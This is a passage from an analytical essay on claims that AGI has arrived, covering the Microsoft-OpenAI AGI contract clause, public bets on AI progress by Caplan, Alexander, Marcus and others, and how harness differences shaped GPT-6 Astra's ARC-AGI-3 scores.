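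In the medical example, models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. A doctor who diagnosed a patient without the relevant scan would arouse suspicion, because the diagnosis must have come from somewhere else. A model that behaves this way may score well on an exam but fail with real patients whose cases differ slightly from the exam's.

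They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the researchers had told them about the uncertainty. This is good evidence against relying on answers alone, since work constantly involves thin or conflicting evidence, and in those cases matching scores would mislead an employer.

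The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Both depend on how people use AI as well as on what it can do, and a firm can fail to profit from a capable system. Both also date from 2025 and predate the models Worley was writing about.

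The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the definition of general intelligence should include reliability. Chen and colleagues think that errors don't disqualify a machine because they don't disqualify people, while their critics think that a generally intelligent system wouldn't fail after small changes to a task. Testers could narrow the disagreement by giving people and models the same jobs, changing a detail in each, and comparing how much performance drops. This wouldn't satisfy Maudlin, who cares how a system arrives at its answers, but users would learn more from it than from another exam score.

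### Whether a declaration is worth acting on

In May 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a company's declaration of AGI should not change anybody's plans. They were responding to commentators who had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. Such a declaration, they wrote, is "not an actionable event", whichever definition of AGI the company uses.

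Nobody could doubt that the atomic bomb worked once it exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. AGI has no comparable moment. Its economic effects depend on products, training, laws and reorganized workplaces, which took decades to develop for electricity and computers. Its dangers depend partly on power, meaning what people allow a system to do, and a capable system without access to bank accounts or laboratories has little power. The effects that would make AGI important are therefore still undecided when a company releases a model, and only later observers could say whether that model was AGI.

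Declaring that AGI is here can be more than hype if people have agreed beforehand to act on the declaration. Kahn reports that Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft a role in selling OpenAI's models, but that this role did not extend to AGI. Under a contract that ties money or rights to AGI, a declaration can have practical consequences even if the technology has not changed.

Worley in effect gave a different reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, though he was not addressing them. He hoped that his declaration would wake people up and lead them to press governments for action, including a pause in development. One of his commenters passed on an analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord that shows how an arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it gets everybody to act at once. Hikers walking up a mountain into a cloud cannot say exactly where the cloud began, but at some point they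 have to rope themselves together.

Worley had not told his readers what to do, and one of them asked. Another commenter feared that people would look at the current models, feel underwhelmed and ignore later warnings, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. That commenter preferred to show people what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, because the comparison would be alarming whether or not they agreed on a definition of AGI. This approach would achieve most of what Worley wants without using the word AGI.

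Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about a declaration of AGI that commits no one to anything. Their claim that the effects will take decades is less secure. They admit they could be wrong about AI speeding up AI research without limit, and they recommend early warning systems in case it does. But as they say, these systems would have to detect the acceleration itself, which could come before or after anything people call AGI.

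Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Sloan, who thinks companies profit from keeping AGI in the future. They thought companies that had promised AGI within a few years would have enormous incentives to declare that they had delivered it. Both incentives could be real, and a company could respond to them by claiming to have AGI one week and saying the next that it is still to come.

### What the declarers did next

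If declaring that AGI is here forces commitment, the people who declare it or the companies they are aiming at should afterwards set measurable goals with dates or withdraw old promises. If it feeds hype, people should repeat the claim without the definition of AGI it was based on. The record is thin but can be compared with both predictions.

Altman's statements fit Sloan's diagnosis better than his remedy. In February, he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still required many medium-sized breakthroughs. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reported on February 23 that he had said at an event in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point".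 Within months, he had described AGI as already past, more or less here, and still approaching. He withdrew the declaration, which put the goal back in the future. OpenAI had a dated goal, to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, but it had announced that in October 2025, before Sloan wrote.

Sequoia Capital comes closest to making a commitment. Its essay says that agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, and that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every seven months. It predicts tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028 and a full year by 2034. The first date follows from the arithmetic: four doublings turn 30 minutes into eight hours, and take

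4 × 7 = 28 months

which leads from January 2026 to May 2028. The weak point is "reliably". The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its best-known measure counts the length of task that a model completes half the time. One of Worley's commenters was already putting the limit at about 12 hours in February 2026. If success half the time is enough, the 2028 prediction may have come true within weeks, but if "reliably" means 95% of the time, it might still fail. Sequoia also loses nothing under the terms of its own essay if the dates are wrong.

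By April, the firm had turned to promoting the opportunity. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes an event at which one partner compared AI to the arrival of cars and advised founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest companies have deployed. This advice answers "what now?", but it is a sales strategy that nobody could score as right or wrong.

In 2023, Huang defined AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). On the podcast, he could have said which tests AI had passed, but he accepted Fridman's definition instead.

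Worley published a follow-up suggesting what to do. Sloan finished his newsletter, and in June he argued in *The story is computers* (2026) that language models should mostly make people reflect on the power of all computers, rather than be seen as a separate revolution. This argument is at least consistent with wanting to deflate the promises. But no AI company appears to have answered him, and a novelist's newsletter may have been too small to put pressure on anyone.

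An earlier declaration had more prominent backers. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compared the models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Companies still treated AGI as a goal after the essay appeared. Kahn quotes Altman writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", as though it had yet to be built.

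The evidence on hype is mixed. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* left Fridman's definition out of the headline and explained it in the article. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* did the same, though a summary under the headline noted that the claim depended on the definition. But Kahn's headline said that nobody could agree on what AGI meant, and Find a Way's was about the definition. Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* included both Altman's claim and his retreat from it in the headline. All of the articles gave the qualifications to the claims, as did about half of the headlines.

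Three days after Sloan's essay appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his widely read blog. He kept "AGI is here!" and the explanation of generality but cut the strategic argument, so readers who didn't follow the link saw the definition without the challenge to the companies.

Forecasts barely moved while most of these declarations were being made. The Metaculus median for general AI fell by only two months between the end of October 2025 and February 26, 2026, by which time everyone in the table except Huang had made their declaration. It then fell by more than two years, but over that period companies released much stronger models, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra brought a new round of AGI claims in September. A handful of cases and a few dozen pages of coverage are too little evidence to show what caused what. The forecasters may have ignored the declarations,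 or they may have already taken account of the models that prompted the declarations.

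## Declarations with something at stake: the Microsoft-OpenAI contract and public bets

Sloan hoped that declaring AGI would make companies answer for their products, but nobody stood to lose anything if it didn't. Between 2019 and 2026, a declaration by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology. A few writers and researchers have also bet their own money on what AI will be able to do. Their stakes were far smaller, but they published their terms, so anyone can check the results.

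### A contract that depended on AGI

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power and decided to raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of the arrangement over the years. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI.

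The board was therefore judging a question in which its own company had a large interest. A declaration would have freed OpenAI to sell its best technology without Microsoft, which would have lost access to something it had invested in. The only public definition, in OpenAI's Charter, would have been very hard to apply in a dispute.

In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete test, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. The figure does not appear in the companies' public statements, so it rests on this report.

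A profit threshold gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off before being able to pay it. But the threshold had little to do with whether a system matched human ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product with narrow abilities, and a system that outperformed every professional might earn nothing if it cost too much to run. The threshold also still required judgement, because accountants can check the profits a company has made but not the profits its systems have the "ability" to make.

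The arrangement came under strain in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. The press article *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* put the potential loss at up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September but gave few details, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*. TechRepublic describes months of uncertainty over who would decide when AGI had arrived. Both companies had leverage, since Microsoft could hold up the restructuring and OpenAI could declare AGI.

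Microsoft and OpenAI announced a settlement on October 28. Microsoft supported the restructuring and afterward held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify it. The announcement did not name the experts, explain who would choose them or give the definition of AGI they would use. The settlement reduced the number of things that depended on the panel's verdict, and a further agreement in April 2026 reduced it again.

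| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

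The payments alone made the panel's verdict valuable. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report, puts OpenAI's revenue share at 20%, so on every $10 billion of revenue it covered, a verdict of AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion. Microsoft would have lost the same amount but, as the owner of 27% of OpenAI, would have recovered part of it. Ignoring taxes, its net loss would have been

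$2 billion × (1 − 0.27) = $1.46 billion

OpenAI never publicly submitted a declaration to the panel. The process was in force in February 2026, when Altman said OpenAI had basically built AGI and then retracted the claim. On February 27, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The contract gave Altman a reason to be careful with the term, but there is no public evidence that this is why he retracted the claim.

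Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. They are clearly right about the payments, but outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's access to research methods still depends on the panel, because the companies left that out of the summary.

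The companies said they wanted the new terms for certainty and predictability. The terms depend on a fixed date, 2030, which neither side can bring forward by relabeling a product. OpenAI also wanted to pursue other business. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, and in return it got a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but a panel could no longer stop the payments. OpenAI could therefore talk about AGI when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September without any known effect on what it owed Microsoft.

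### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course, and it got a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies promised far more than they delivered. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed, and the two made a bet in January 2023.

*AI Bet!* gives the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A− on at least five. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid him in advance. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and substitute an older one.

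Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had done badly on. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote, but he didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

That estimate was reasonable. If an AI has a probability *p* of getting an A on each exam, and the results are independent, its chance of at least five As in six is

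6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

This comes to 89% if *p* is 0.9, but only 66% if *p* is 0.8. A single A could not show which value was closer to the truth. Barnett graded GPT-4's answers himself and also gave it an A, but he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure current AI could win the bet.

Caplan had wondered whether GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the midterm, which gave the answers. So he tested GPT-4 on an exam from a new course with no earlier exams, and it got the highest score in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). This makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could pass economics exams in general. GPT-4 scored four points out of 90 on questions from a University of Rochester course, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

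The bet's weak point is that Caplan, one of the bettors, also grades the exams. On the new exam, he took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because GPT-4 hadn't said that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the idea was misguided. A reader complained that he was penalizing the model for disagreeing with his politics. Still, he gave GPT-4 A's when a lower grade would have helped him win the bet.

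Neither Caplan nor Barnett appears to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is more than two years away. A Manifold page from early 2025, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed Caplan's chance of winning at 7%. Caplan has little financial reason to concede early, since he already has Barnett's money and inflation reduces the value of what he would repay.

### Alexander's five pictures

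Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 on whether image models would master compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most such errors, which Vitor thought was naive.

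Alexander gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

These terms were strict about details but lenient about reliability. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

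1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and the model would succeed on three or more prompts about 77% of the time. Alexander would probably win the bet with a model that gave a user the wrong picture nine times out of ten.

He claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, because he judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. Imagen wouldn't draw people, which the terms didn't cover, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it was wearing a little hat.

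Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, had ten raters check the images. Only the prompt about a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether a globe on a llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander retracted his claim, apologized to Vitor and added the episode to his blog's list of mistakes, according to the notice reproduced in *Edwin Chen*, an unofficial index of the blog.

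When Surge AI tested newer models in January 2024, its founder, Edwin Chen, accepted the images for only two of the five prompts. The community prediction on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had given a 90% chance of a win that satisfied Chen. Forecasters had to predict both the quality of the images and how strictly Chen would judge them, and they misjudged at least one of these.

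On the agreed date in 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Gwern ruled for Alexander, though he had to allow for the image's yellow tint to count the basketball as red. Alexander wrote that the judges were probably right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to have got some scenes right by coincidence.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, accepted the result but not the conclusion that image models had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. He asked 4o for a new scene that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported that 4o failed a harder prompt of his own. He suspected that people would struggle to hold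 such a prompt in memory too, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. Marcus is right that success on five familiar prompts is weak evidence of how a model will handle a customer's next request. He offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus already had a bet running to the same date with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

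1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it without making anything up.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
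5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
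10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone taking Brundage's side only for the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning, since 20 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.91. But both men have promised to donate their share whatever happens, so the result only changes which charities get the money.

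The threshold is harder to reach than it may look, because a system that can't write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery can complete at most seven tasks. Suppose AI has an independent 30% chance of completing each of those three. If it completes all the other tasks, Brundage needs at least one of the three and has a 66% chance of winning. If it fails one of the others, he needs at least two, and his chance falls to 22%. A reader commented that these three tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

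The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion. Developers may do some tailoring for the tasks but can't use ten completely separate systems. The judges can also count a task that no system has attempted if they think it was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's weakly general AI question, which could stay open because nobody runs the tests. But the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done, as well as decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber".

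Marcus and Brundage have already clarified the terms of the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. They limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced back to them with a limited amount of extra reading. The AI must convert all 20 papers. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time.

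The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games are encouraging for the video game task but not conclusive, because those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

### What the stakes changed

| Case | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, from October 2025 | Any that OpenAI declared to be AGI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Expert panel |
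| Caplan and Barnett | An AI of Barnett's choice | One attempt per exam | Caplan's students | Six midterms | Caplan, with an appeal |
| Alexander and Vitor | Best image model of June 2025 | Ten images per prompt | Nobody | Five prompts | Gwern, if they disagreed |
| Marcus and Brundage | AI with limited tailoring | Modest cost per task | Ordinary adults to Nobel laureates | Ten tasks | Agreed panel |

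The bettors wrote clearer criteria than most people who declared AGI in early 2026, probably because each had an opponent with a reason to look for loopholes. Caplan and Barnett even agreed on what would happen if one of them died. But an exam is easier to define precisely than general intelligence, and Marcus and Brundage had to leave much more to their judges. Microsoft and OpenAI had by far the most at stake, and they eventually removed AGI from the payment terms rather than finding a better test for it.

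Stakes also made it easier to see who had been wrong. Alexander could hardly keep claiming victory after outside raters rejected his pictures, and Caplan published a result that embarrassed him. Barnett has also been on the losing side. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet on slower AI progress, and one of them later admitted that "my AI timelines were simply too long". The sums didn't need to be large, since Alexander's $100 mattered less than the thousands of readers who knew about his bet.

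Other people have not publicly accepted bets on their predictions. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his predictions about AI. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus publicly offered him another bet, which the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). There is no public sign that Musk accepted either offer. This is weak evidence of how confident he was, since even $10 million would hardly matter to him and a public loss would be embarrassing.

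Unlike typical forecasters, people who make these bets tend to be unusually confident, enjoy public argument and have an audience. They also need to find an opponent who disagrees enough to accept the terms. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of completing eight of Marcus's tasks has no reason to offer Brundage's odds. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, below the 91% he would need to break even at the odds he offered.

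## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters and welcomed them to the "AGI era". Since April, OpenAI had been able to talk about AGI without changing what it owed Microsoft. The most striking evidence was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize published a second headline result for Astra that day, a score of 62.7% with the same model and games. Most of the difference came from the harness.

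### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman made claims of different strengths in a single briefing. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back in a few years might decide AGI had arrived at about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a more clearly personal version: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

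A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He did not answer yes or no, which matters to the Polymarket traders waiting for an official announcement. Siegler concluded that OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term.

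Brockman spoke of an AGI era mainly because of Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. Scores for computer use are therefore more relevant to his claim than scores on puzzle games, though they are less dramatic. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work in ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many tasks each model finished, and OpenAI listed no human score for comparison.

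OpenAI was more careful on the launch page than Brockman was. It called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but used "AGI" in the main text only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. It did claim that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score is so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish it from a better model.

Shortly before the briefing, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, and said that declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". In July, according to Gizmodo, he had said he believed "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict.

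A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". His post also advertised Nvidia's role. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently said AGI didn't matter. His opinion adds little evidence, since he sells the processors and had already declared AGI in March, before Astra existed.

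Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what tools and memory the system may use. On ARC-AGI-3, scores differed by 37 points depending on the rules for memory.

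### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional, turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the goal and how the objects behave, then plan a route to the end of each level. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The results ARC Prize reports for Astra come from its Semi-Private set, which it does not publish, so developers have less opportunity to train models on those games.

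An AI system receives each frame as text, along with the level number. Its score, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Thinking for a long time doesn't lower the score, but pressing every button to see what happens does, even if the system eventually finishes.

ARC Prize's human baseline comes from roughly 500 people who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Suppose ten of them try a level, four give up, and the others finish in 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 35, the median of those six results, and the four who gave up don't affect it. ARC Prize can therefore say that humans can solve 100% of the games even though many individuals would get stuck. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

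With the harness that produced the higher scores, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

Astra's notes help explain how. It invented a shorthand for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

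### What each harness keeps between moves

In both harnesses, the model receives the current frame, reasons privately about it and sends back an action. The harnesses differ in what the model still has when the next frame arrives.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. According to OpenAI's July analysis, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of past moves with brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

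The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. The model's private reasoning stays in the conversation for the next move, although ARC Prize cannot read it. When the conversation gets too long, a process called compaction replaces the older material with a summary.

Suppose that on its twelfth move a model works out that stepping on a red tile reverses the controls. In the Provider Adapter, that reasoning is still available on the thirteenth move. In the Standard harness, the model must work out the rule again from the record of its moves unless it wrote the rule down. If the relevant moves have dropped out of the record, it may have to step on another red tile to rediscover the rule.

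ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
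| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW took this to mean that the software around the model mattered more than its reasoning effort. That is clearly true of these runs, but preserved reasoning may not be the whole explanation. A model set to do no reasoning should have little to preserve, so compaction or some other difference in the conversation probably helped too. ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and compaction separately. It also did not explain why Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

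The better results were also cheaper. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, and were about 3.7 times as fast. They were still expensive compared with human testers. ARC Prize's testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, so the $18,817 spent on the best run would have paid for more than 1,000 human attempts.

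### Which score to compare with what

OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in that harness. When it could retain its reasoning and use compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI said it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. A test that removes that earlier reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions most of its users never encounter.

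ARC Prize responds that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, unless every model gets an equivalent adapter.

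A third comparison, from OpenAI's results table, spread furthest. It listed Astra's 99.9% beside Standard harness scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a harness with two changed settings. In kibae's Hacker News thread, *GPT-6 Astra*, one commenter called the scorecard extremely misleading and quoted a note, apparently from the same scorecard, in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would get about 30% in the new harness.

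By that estimate, scores rose from about 30% for Sol to 99.9% for Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and from 7.8% to 62.7% without them. OpenAI could have published either pair and still had the best result of its launch.

According to TNW, the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize's description of it is about memory rather than prompts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* therefore goes too far in describing the adapter as proprietary software that rivals could not use and blaming "heavy prompt optimization" for Astra's scores. Other companies have also reached the top of the scale with their own harnesses. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has an advertised score of 99.95% with a harness that records the game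 in an external log. That is a vendor's own result, but it suggests that good record-keeping is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 now rewards.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a more generous harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize does not treat this as a fair comparison with its human testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

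### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's launch page quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to performance on that test. ARC Prize had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not move the threshold after seeing Astra's result. TNW reported that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

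Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that the player can reach. A manager deciding whether to close a branch can't rely on either condition. One family of puzzles also leaves most of the skills in ARC Prize's definition of AGI untested. Walsh similarly told Information Age that the benchmark measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence.

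A narrower reason is that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark. This requirement is debatable. An AGI might reasonably be expected to learn to take good notes if it knows that it will forget everything else, but few people have to cope with that form of amnesia. The objection about untested skills would still apply even if Astra had scored 100% in both harnesses.

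### What independent tests found

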